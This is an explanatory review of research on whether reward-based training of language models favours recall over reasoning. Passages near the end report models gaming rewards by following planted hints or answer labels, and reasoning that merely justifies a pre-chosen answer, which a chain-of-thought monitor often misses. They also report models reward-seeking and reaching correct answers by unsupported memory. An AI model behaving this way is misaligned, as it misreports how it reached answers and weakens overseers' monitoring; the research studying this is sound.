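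Reward training can also make models memorize false statements. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) collected false statements that six models had made while reasoning toward correct answers. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and then answer the question correctly. The reward applies to the whole attempt, including the false statement.

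Atmakuru and Goyal turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question and tested the models at several points in training. The models' tendency to choose a false statement rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points after the attempt containing it was rewarded, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. Whether the model had taken the statement back made almost no difference.

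The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because GRPO gives a rare correct attempt a larger advantage, which also reinforces any false statement in it more strongly. Choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal don't claim that the models would do both at the same rate. They did find that the models assigned a higher probability to the text of these statements.

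This is the flaw in credit assignment that Karpathy complained about, measured on factual questions. It is a real drawback of rewarding only the final answer, but it isn't a case of recall displacing reasoning, because trivia questions require little reasoning.

### Problems with no answer to recall

During 2026, AI systems solved a number of problems that nobody had solved before. On most tests, a sceptic can suspect that the model had already seen the answer, but that suspicion makes no sense for these problems.

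Paul Erdős's unit-distance problem asks for the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes how an internal model found an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs than he conjectured, by a factor that grows as a power of n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI had not built the model, a general-purpose reasoning model, for mathematics or aimed it at this problem in particular.

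The proof fits the view that new reasoning is made from stored knowledge. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were already known, though their use on this problem appears to be new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, says in the same article that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Arul Shankar, a mathematician who reviewed the result, is more generous in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, where he credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". The remarks are compatible, since using a known tool where few people had thought to use it can be an original idea.

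An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each. No one had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in a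 simpler setting and steered the search towards one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

These proofs show that a model with vast stored knowledge can do more than repeat its training data, which refutes the strongest version of the case against memory. The proofs probably also depended on that knowledge, since a model that hadn't learned the tools of number theory could hardly have applied them to a geometry problem.

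Karpathy claims only that models would reason better if they stored less, and the proofs don't refute this. A model can solve a famous problem even if its memory hurts its reasoning. It might need more attempts, or fail on other problems where a familiar method misleads it. The proofs can't show whether this happens without a comparable model that stores fewer facts.

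## The case that reinforcement learning mostly selects from what pretraining supplied

If reinforcement learning teaches a model very little that it could not already do, memorized knowledge has little new reasoning to crowd out. The best-known case that reinforcement learning teaches models very little new is a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, which won a runner-up award at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

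### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues' main evidence is a set of curves that plot pass@k against k for models before and after RLVR. The trained models do better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtake them as k grows into the tens or hundreds. This happened on six mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and with Llama 3.1 8B. On Minerva, one of the six, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. Programming tasks and questions about images gave similar curves, though the starting models there had already had some fine-tuning.

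A made-up test with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but, as a side effect, lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With eight attempts, however, the base model scores 55% and the trained model 50%, and with 256 attempts the base model nearly always solves both problems. GRPO does little to prevent the loss on the second problem, because at a 2% success rate about 85% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt and so produce no update.

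Real success rates changed in much the same way. After training, Qwen2.5 7B solved more of the Minerva problems nearly every time and fewer only occasionally, but the number it never solved also rose. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Smaller tests gave similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught it the expected format, and longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. Verma reports in *What Broke & Why* that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, while its trained version solved 19. A longer run was cancelled because of this result.

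Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. The base model gave the trained model's responses about the same perplexity as its own likelier responses, so training had apparently not produced text that was unfamiliar to the base model. But this test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. Perplexity is also an average, so a single unlikely but decisive step may barely change it. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

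Training can raise pass@k at large k, however. Yue and colleagues compared the same base model with a version trained to imitate solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. The distilled model stayed ahead of the base model at every k. The limit therefore seems to come from training a model only on its own attempts.

### Lucky guesses

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that lucky guesses inflate the base models' scores in mathematics when k is large. It counts an attempt as correct only if a second language model also approves the written steps. This check removes flawed solutions from the base models' totals, while the trained models still score high under its strictest version. The checker, a model with 8 billion parameters, could make mistakes too.

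Yue and colleagues manually checked the GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Of these 25 problems, 24 had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning. On AIME, five out of six did, leaving out one unclear case. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also inspected a random sample of outputs and found valid reasoning behind most correct answers. Lucky guesses probably exaggerate the base models' lead in mathematics, but they can't explain the same crossing in programming.

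### One format out of several

Qwen's developers have not disclosed all their training data, so nobody can check which of a trained model's habits came from pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The pretraining text combined mathematical documents with up to three large sets of worked problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 gave solutions as code in recognizably different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 gave them in ordinary language, so the researchers could tell which set a model was imitating.

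Before reinforcement learning, the models mixed the formats. Rewarding correct answers to GSM8K questions made them converge on one format, usually within one pass through the questions, and most of the accuracy gain came during that switch. The small models usually converged on TinyGSM's code. In one comparison, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture converged on ordinary language, although it had used that format least and TinyGSM's code had been the most accurate.

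Models usually settled on the most accurate format, but not always. When the pretraining text contained four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, a small model initially gave 62% of its answers in that format and 28% in TinyGSM's, then switched to TinyGSM's. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format and its accuracy fell. In that case, a heavily repeated format displaced a better one. But both formats were ways of working through a problem, so stored answers didn't replace reasoning.

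Format explained only part of the improvement. The GSM8K training also raised one larger model's score on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, from 33.4% to 43.8%. Models that had seen similar problems in pretraining gained the most. On recent AIME problems, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@64 improved, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues' account would predict.

### Questions gained and lost

The main challenge to that account came from ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning on varied tasks. A penalty keeps the trained model close to a copy called the reference model, which ProRL periodically resets. ProRL reported that the trained model solved problems the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

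Four of ProRL's eight authors later helped test it with many more attempts per question. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared which questions models could solve before and after training, allowing up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

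| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumbered gains for every model. Some of both will be due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in 8,000 attempts could easily miss it in the next 8,000. But chance alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, and ProRL lost more than three times as many questions as it gained.

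Training greatly improved reliability. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL's single-attempt accuracy was 96%, compared with 12% for the starting model, though both solved every puzzle with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other kinds of puzzle, it was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, so ProRL's developers were right that some gains go beyond reliability. Of the 48 gained questions, 39 were outside mathematics. The starting model had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it was not an ordinary base model.

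"Lost" here means very unlikely rather than impossible, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. If a model fails a question 8,192 times in a row, its success rate on that question is probably below about 0.04%, which puts a correct answer out of reach in practice. This is also why reinforcement learning can look like both selection and discovery. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one in ten, the model could already produce that solution before training, but nobody would have found it by sampling.

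*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems that a base model had failed in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. A falling total therefore does not prove that a model learned nothing new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses, which is that training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it ever samples a rare correct one.

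Studies disagree on whether longer training helps. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training widens it again. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite on two benchmarks, where coverage rose midway through the run but ended below its starting point. But their run lasted only 300 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

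### A study with known training data

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suspected that the two sides were testing different kinds of problems. To find out, they needed models whose whole training they controlled. (Xiang Yue, of Carnegie Mellon, is not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k study.)

The experiments used arithmetic word problems generated from diagrams of quantities that depend on one another. A problem might give the number of lions in a zoo, say that there are twice as many elephants, and ask for the total. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and the same diagram can become a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of these problems, all with 2 to 10 operations. An attempt counted as correct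 only if every required step and the final answer matched the diagram, so guessing the final answer was not enough.

Zhang and colleagues then applied GRPO to about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. The results depended on how far the test problems went beyond pretraining.

| Operations in the test problem | Base model with 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
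|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | solves nearly all | pass@1 rises, pass@128 does not |
| 11–14 | solves some | pass@128 rises after training on 11–14 |
| 15–20 | solves almost none | pass@128 rises after training on 11–14 |

The gains in pass@128 reached 42 percentage points and were largest when the model trained on problems that it usually failed but sometimes solved. When it trained on problems of 17–20 operations, its reward stayed near zero throughout. Training on problems of 7–10 operations, most of which it could already solve, also helped little. Training on 11–14 operations improved its performance even on problems with 15–20, which were longer than any it had seen at either stage. It must have combined familiar steps into longer chains, since its training text contained no solutions of that length to select from.

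A second experiment tested how much of a new setting a model needs to see in pretraining. The pretraining text covered one story setting at every level up to 20 operations, and a second only in problems with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at all levels. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the model failed to transfer its skill to it. At 1%, the model could solve even 20-operation problems in the second setting, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. The model apparently needed to know the new setting's vocabulary and simplest steps, and could transfer the rest from the old one.

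On easier problems in the second setting, the correct solutions mostly copied the structure of solutions from the first setting. On problems with more than ten operations, more of the correct solutions had new structures.

### Headroom

These results explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily, and found that reinforcement learning mostly improved reliability. ProRL's clearest successes were on artificial puzzles that are rare in ordinary text. In a talk at NeurIPS, Yang Yue cited the Zhang study as one possible way past the limits he had found.

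The explanation is incomplete because it predicts that pass@k will stay flat on well-covered problems, not that it will fall. ProRL had room to improve, with 793 questions that neither model ever solved, but it still lost more than it gained. The losses seem to need a separate explanation, such as the early commitment to wrong approaches.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning added nothing to pass@128 where coverage was heaviest. The base model already solved nearly all of those problems within 128 attempts, so the score could not rise much further. The lack of improvement is therefore not evidence that pretraining gets in the way.

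Another experiment tests whether heavy pretraining harms reasoning or just leaves reinforcement learning less room to improve it. Zhang and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning the same, on problems with 11–14 operations, and varied the share of harder problems in pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most when that share was moderate. At 20%, it raised pass@128 on problems with 15–20 operations by more than 22 points. With a larger share, it added less, but the final scores kept rising because the base model started from a higher level. If heavy coverage of hard problems had blocked reasoning, the most thoroughly pretrained models would have finished with lower scores.

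Coverage here means practice with a type of problem. Zhang and colleagues removed exact duplicates, so no test problem appeared in training and the models had no answers to recall. Their results therefore count against the idea that more pretraining reduces the ability to reason, but they don't show whether this holds for models that have memorized the test.

### Rare moves in chess

Researchers can study how training changes a model's choices more closely in chess, because a puzzle has a known best move and they can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them on puzzles with GRPO.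 A model earned the reward only if it found every move of the solution.

The better a model had learned to predict human moves, the better it did on puzzles after reinforcement learning. Across models, the rank correlation between pretraining error and later puzzle score was −0.93 with little reinforcement learning and −0.99 with a lot. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics, at 14 stages of pretraining between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

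This is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' argument, based on their Go experiment, that imitation hinders later learning. Reinforcement learning achieved little when it started from a weakly pretrained chess model. But pretraining also had diminishing returns. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Shen and colleagues did not test a model with no pretraining, so their results don't show whether one trained only by reward would eventually do better.

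Pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favored. These two effects partly cancel in the overall score. A move with a probability just under 5% would still turn up in most sets of 64 attempts, so some of the gains on hard puzzles are also selection from moves the model could already produce. Shen and colleagues also point to earlier work in which reward suddenly jumped on some unsolved problems and never changed on others.

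A model that chooses good chess moves may not reason well about them. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to name the best move directly. After reinforcement learning, it became their strongest player, but its written reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose. A model fine-tuned on sequences of several moves played about as well, and its reasoning was consistent with its moves.

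### New procedures from old steps

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can build something new comes from a small network trained on an artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used an alphabet of 20 letters and rules that replace a letter with a short string. If k can become "csj" and t can become "ka", then a model can contract "csja" to "ka" and "ka" to "t". In pretraining, the network saw long chains of these single steps in both directions. In reinforcement learning, it received a long string to reduce to one letter, and it was rewarded only if its chain was correctly formatted and ended in the right letter.

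The network could write at most 256 tokens, and for 40% of the training problems a solution in single steps would not fit. Those problems required shortcuts, such as going straight from "csja" to "t", and the pretraining data contained no shortcuts. On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the network could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

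Because the rules are known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step the network wrote. The network first got better at single steps. After about 12,500 rounds of training, valid shortcuts overtook single steps, and by the end the network was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

They also compared GRPO with a simpler method that keeps the successful attempts and trains the network to imitate them. That method improved faster at first and then stalled, partly because it copied invalid steps that happened to occur in successful attempts. GRPO also learns from failures. Whether it encourages a given kind of step depends on the sign of

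(share of right attempts that contain it) − (share of wrong attempts that contain it)

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. The step's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages it, while imitating the successes would reinforce it.

The shortcuts still depended on pretraining. When contractions rarely followed one another in the pretraining text, the network never reliably learned to compress them into shortcuts, even if the text contained just as many contractions overall.

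With a higher token limit, the base model might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time, and the result would look less dramatic. Reinforcement learning taught the model a shorter way to do something it could already partly do. But people often get better at mathematics this way too, and the complete shortcut was not in the training text, so reinforcement learning could not simply have selected it.

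Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which had to simplify logic circuits within 128 tokens. At the four levels where working in single steps would exceed that limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits per level, with 16 attempts at each circuit. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The trained model also applied one shortcut that its training had never required, in 7 of the 9 circuits where it was useful. It never applied another shortcut, which had a different structure and was useful in 11 circuits.

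### From small models to large ones

Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 100 million parameters on nothing but arithmetic stories. The direction of their results may carry over to commercial models, but the numbers probably won't. In their experiment, 1% of pretraining was 100 million tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 1% would be 150 billion, and the experiment can't show whether a model needs a certain share of its text or a certain amount. It is also hard to tell where pretraining coverage ends in real text, so developers have to estimate the edge of competence from a model's success rate.

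The tests on larger models give each side some support. Qwen3-4B learned new shortcuts, but the task was designed to require them. Yue and colleagues found the usual crossing in Magistral Medium, which they describe as close to the best reasoning models of 2025. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the strongest current models because it requires the base models, which the leading companies don't release.

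Zhang et al., Shen et al. and Abdulsalam et al. all kept their test problems out of the training data. That made the effects of reinforcement learning easier to measure, but it also meant that the models had to work out their answers, whereas a model that has memorized an answer can earn the reward by recalling it.

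## Which the reward strengthens when a model can either recall or derive

When a model has memorized some of its training problems, rewarding correct answers can strengthen either recall or derivation. Simple algebra shows what determines which one is strengthened, and a few experiments have come close to testing this.

### A model with two routes

The model in this illustration leaves out nearly everything about a real network. On each attempt, it recalls an answer with probability q and derives one otherwise. It has memorized a share c of the training problems. Recall succeeds on those and fails on the rest, while derivation succeeds at the same rate, d, on every problem. The model can't tell which problems it has memorized, so q is the same for all of them. Its average reward is

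average reward = q × c + (1 − q) × d

Training adjusts the log-odds of recall, log(q ÷ (1 − q)). Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average push on the log-odds is the slope of the reward:

push on recall = q(1 − q)(c − d)

The sign of the push depends only on which route succeeds more often. Suppose the model has memorized 30% of the problems and uses the two routes equally. If derivation succeeds 10% of the time, the push is 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.1) = +0.05, and recall grows. If derivation succeeds 60% of the time, the push is −0.075, and recall shrinks. Memorized problems in the training set therefore make a model rely on recall only if derivation succeeds less often than recall does.

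How often the model already recalls affects only how fast training shifts it between recalling and deriving. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when the model uses both routes equally and about 0.02 when it uses one of them 2% of the time, so the model is slow to take up a rarely used route even if that route is much better. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics" in its account of how a model's starting point shapes reinforcement learning.

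GRPO's division by the standard deviation can move the break-even point, because it gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. In the example with 30% memorized and equal use of both routes, recall stops growing once derivation succeeds about 21% of the time, compared with 30% without the division. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) notes that some later methods drop the division.

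The formula is a special case of a more general rule. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that traits spread through reinforcement learning according to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that is fixed for each output,

change in average trait = covariance of (probability after the update ÷ probability before) with the trait

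Training makes a trait more common if it correlates with success, even if the reward doesn't measure it. For the trait "the model recalled this answer", the covariance with the reward is exactly q(1 − q)(c − d), where q is the probability that the model recalls the answer, c is its success rate when it recalls, and d is its success rate when it derives.

### When derivation improves with practice

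So far the success rate of derivation, d, has been fixed, but training is meant to raise it. If derived attempts improve d by the same learning rule, the push on the log-odds of a successful derivation is (1 − q) × d(1 − d), where q is the share of attempts that use recall. A model that recalls on 90% of its attempts therefore gets a tenth as much practice at deriving as a model that always derives.

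The table shows a model that has memorized 30% of the problems and starts out deriving correctly 10% of the time. The last column compares each case with a model that never recalls.

| Attempts recalled at the start | Attempts recalled at the peak | Training needed for derivation to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 67% | 2.6 times as much |
| 90% | 97% | about 20 times as much |

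Recall grows until derivation succeeds 30% of the time, then declines. If recall sometimes fails, derivation always catches up eventually, so in this version recall only delays derivation. But a twentyfold delay could easily outlast a training run. The formulas also describe averages, while real training uses small samples. When the model recalls 97% of the time, about three quarters of groups of eight attempts contain no derived attempt.

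### Telling familiar problems from new ones

A real model may have some sense of whether it has seen a problem before. If it can recall at different rates on memorized and new problems, the push on recall is

- q(1 − q)(1 − d) on a memorized problem, where recall always succeeds
- −q(1 − q)d on a new problem, where recall always fails

The reward now strengthens recall on memorized problems and derivation on new ones, whatever the share of each, which makes the model more accurate. If the model has memorized 30% of the problems and derives the correct answer 60% of the time, recalling the memorized answers and deriving the rest gives an accuracy of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%.

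Memorized problems no longer give the model practice in deriving. Losing 30% of the practice is a modest setback, but if the model had memorized 95% of the training set, only one problem in twenty would still exercise derivation. The model would also lose the most practice on the kinds of problem it most often memorizes, so it might be least prepared for altered versions of famous ones.

A model can lose practice at deriving answers even if it doesn't come to recall them more often. GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, so a problem whose answer the model always recalls gives it no practice. Even if the model recalls the answer on only 90% of attempts and tries to derive it on the rest, succeeding 20% of the time, 92% of all attempts are correct. About half of all groups of eight then contain no failure and produce no update.

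These results rest on the assumptions that the reward depends only on the final answer and that derivation works equally well on memorized and new problems. The most important assumption is that recall and derivation are separate, so that strengthening one does nothing for the other. The two compete less the more they overlap, and they did overlap on factual questions, where models often recalled a fact by listing related ones first.

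### Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers rarely know which problems a model has memorized, but they can give it a shortcut whose success rate they control. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer used hints as the shortcut. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, such as (36 + 22) × 6, and told it which option another person had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The accuracy of the hints therefore corresponds to c, and the model's skill at arithmetic corresponds to d.

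They ran each condition three times, with 1,600 questions per run, and then tested the models with wrong hints.

| Hints correct during training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

When the same model trained without hints, it learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. In five of the runs with hints, then, the model learned to follow the hint instead of a skill it could have learned almost perfectly. Other runs with equally accurate hints may have avoided this because derivation happened to gain an early lead over hint-following. The covariance rule accounted for the average change in hint-following to within 0.016, where 1 would mean switching to every wrong hint. But it can't forecast which runs will go wrong, because it compares the model before and after each update.

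A more reliable shortcut produced the same failure on harder problems. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult mathematics questions, each numbered with its own correct answer. They continued until the model earned more reward than one trained normally. Its performance then collapsed when they removed the numbers or made them misleading. In the illustration's terms, the shortcut always worked and derivation often failed, and reward should favour the shortcut most strongly under those conditions.

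Unlike a hint in the prompt, an answer stored in the parameters may be recalled only partly or not at all. These experiments show that the reward can favor an easy method over a better one the model hasn't yet learned, but they don't show how often memorized answers have this effect.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always favor the familiar option either. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models played a game in which a key usually worked but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. Although most rewarded games involved the key, training moved the models towards the better choice, as the illustration predicts. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the text the models had learned from, they learned to make it in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. But when it was much rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit of using the key and left the models performing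 worse than before.

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more pessimistic theorem. If a shortcut predicts the reward so well that real reasoning adds nothing, and is also much easier to learn, training on final answers favors the shortcut. More training data of the same kind doesn't help, because the shortcut works on that data too. This result depends heavily on its assumptions, which recall satisfies only if the model has memorized nearly every training problem. The theorem also measures how hard something is to learn from a random starting point, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a model that has already learned many procedures.

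### What varied training favors

Training on many kinds of problems may change whether reinforcement learning strengthens recall or derivation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks.

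Suppose training spreads 10,000 attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind gets 100 attempts of practice, while a strategy that works on all of them gets 10,000.

Apollo worries about reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what will score well instead of what the user wants. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first.

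One can infer from this that varied problems should favor derivation over recall, because a method such as factoring works on thousands of problems and a stored answer works on only one. A commenter on *Physics of RL* makes the related point that arithmetic probably generalizes well across tasks without being a form of reward-seeking.

But the habit of searching memory can generalize too. In the trivia experiments, rewarding models for recalling some facts made them better at recalling others. If a varied training set consists entirely of well-known problems, training will reward searching memory on all of them. Variety should therefore help derivation most when it adds problems the model has not memorized.

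### Whether real models have two routes

The illustration treats recall and derivation as separate, and there is some evidence inside real networks for a distinction of this kind. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, just before it began to answer. Some questions needed reasoning, like (5 + 2) × 3, and others needed memory, like the capital of the United States. They then calculated

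direction = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions

The same direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects, formats and languages. Strengthening it in a model's activations improved performance on reasoning tasks, so it seems to influence how the model answers. In three of the four model families, the direction was much the same in the base model and the instruction-tuned version. The distinction therefore probably arises in pretraining and would already be there for reinforcement learning to shift.

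The shift between recall and reasoning is gradual, however, so the illustration's single choice between two routes is too simple. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question needed, from 0 to 1. The model's activity tended to lie further along the direction for questions with higher ratings, with rank correlations of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. Programming questions, which draw on both abilities, fell near the middle.

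The direction also comes from comparing different questions, but recall and derivation compete for reward on the same question. A model might represent a question as arithmetic and still recall the answer. The retrieval circuits that researchers have traced in Qwen models come closer to illustrating this competition.

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (AAAI 2026), Yang, Gao and Wu told 15 models to answer each question twice, first immediately and then after written reasoning. They treated the immediate answer as retrieval and any change in accuracy as the contribution of reasoning. On MMLU, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 19.0 percentage points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but lowered it by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science.

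Reasoning changed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's quick answers from wrong to right on 13.8% of questions and from right to wrong on 17.7%. Larger models changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. Even if the small model had memorized nothing word for word, deriving an answer would often be less successful than answering quickly.

Yang, Gao and Wu's method probably counts some reasoning as memory, because it assumes that a quick answer is pure retrieval. A network computes a great deal before it writes anything, and it can work out a short sum without showing any steps. Ma and Hewitt's model still solved about a quarter of the MATH problems with its reasoning left empty. It may have memorized some of those answers, but a short answer alone doesn't show that it did.

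Long answers can mislead in the opposite way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its final answer after each written step. Models that relied on a planted hint usually had high confidence very early, and much of the reasoning that followed only justified an answer they had already reached. A GPT-4o monitor that read the written steps was much worse at spotting these cases than a method that tracked the model's confidence. On the mathematics questions with hidden answers, the monitor's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.62, against 0.90 for the confidence method.

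### Right answers reached by wrong methods

Planted hints are artificial, but models also reach correct answers on ordinary science benchmarks without the reasoning the problems are meant to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a solution as a "hack" if the answer was correct but a search, a guess or an unsupported memory replaced an essential step. They allowed solutions to use a different method from the official one or to cite a standard theorem.

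In one physics problem, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck on the forces, wrote that it had seen this before, and gave the correct answer, a parabola, from memory with two lines of justification. In a chemistry problem, it had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by weight. It recalled the correct answer, thallium sulfate, and confirmed that it fit, but never checked the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%).

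The audit flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. These rates include flagged solutions with wrong answers. Among correct answers on the two harder levels, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models, five of which appear below.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
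|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Three language models flagged solutions as hacks by majority vote. On 300 solutions that experts had labeled, their verdicts matched the experts' labels about 75% of the time, missing 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagging 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable where hacks are common, but at these error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks. The comparison between models is also uneven, because Gemini and Opus 4.7 were on the panel and did not judge their own work. Flagging one of their solutions took both remaining votes instead of two out of three.

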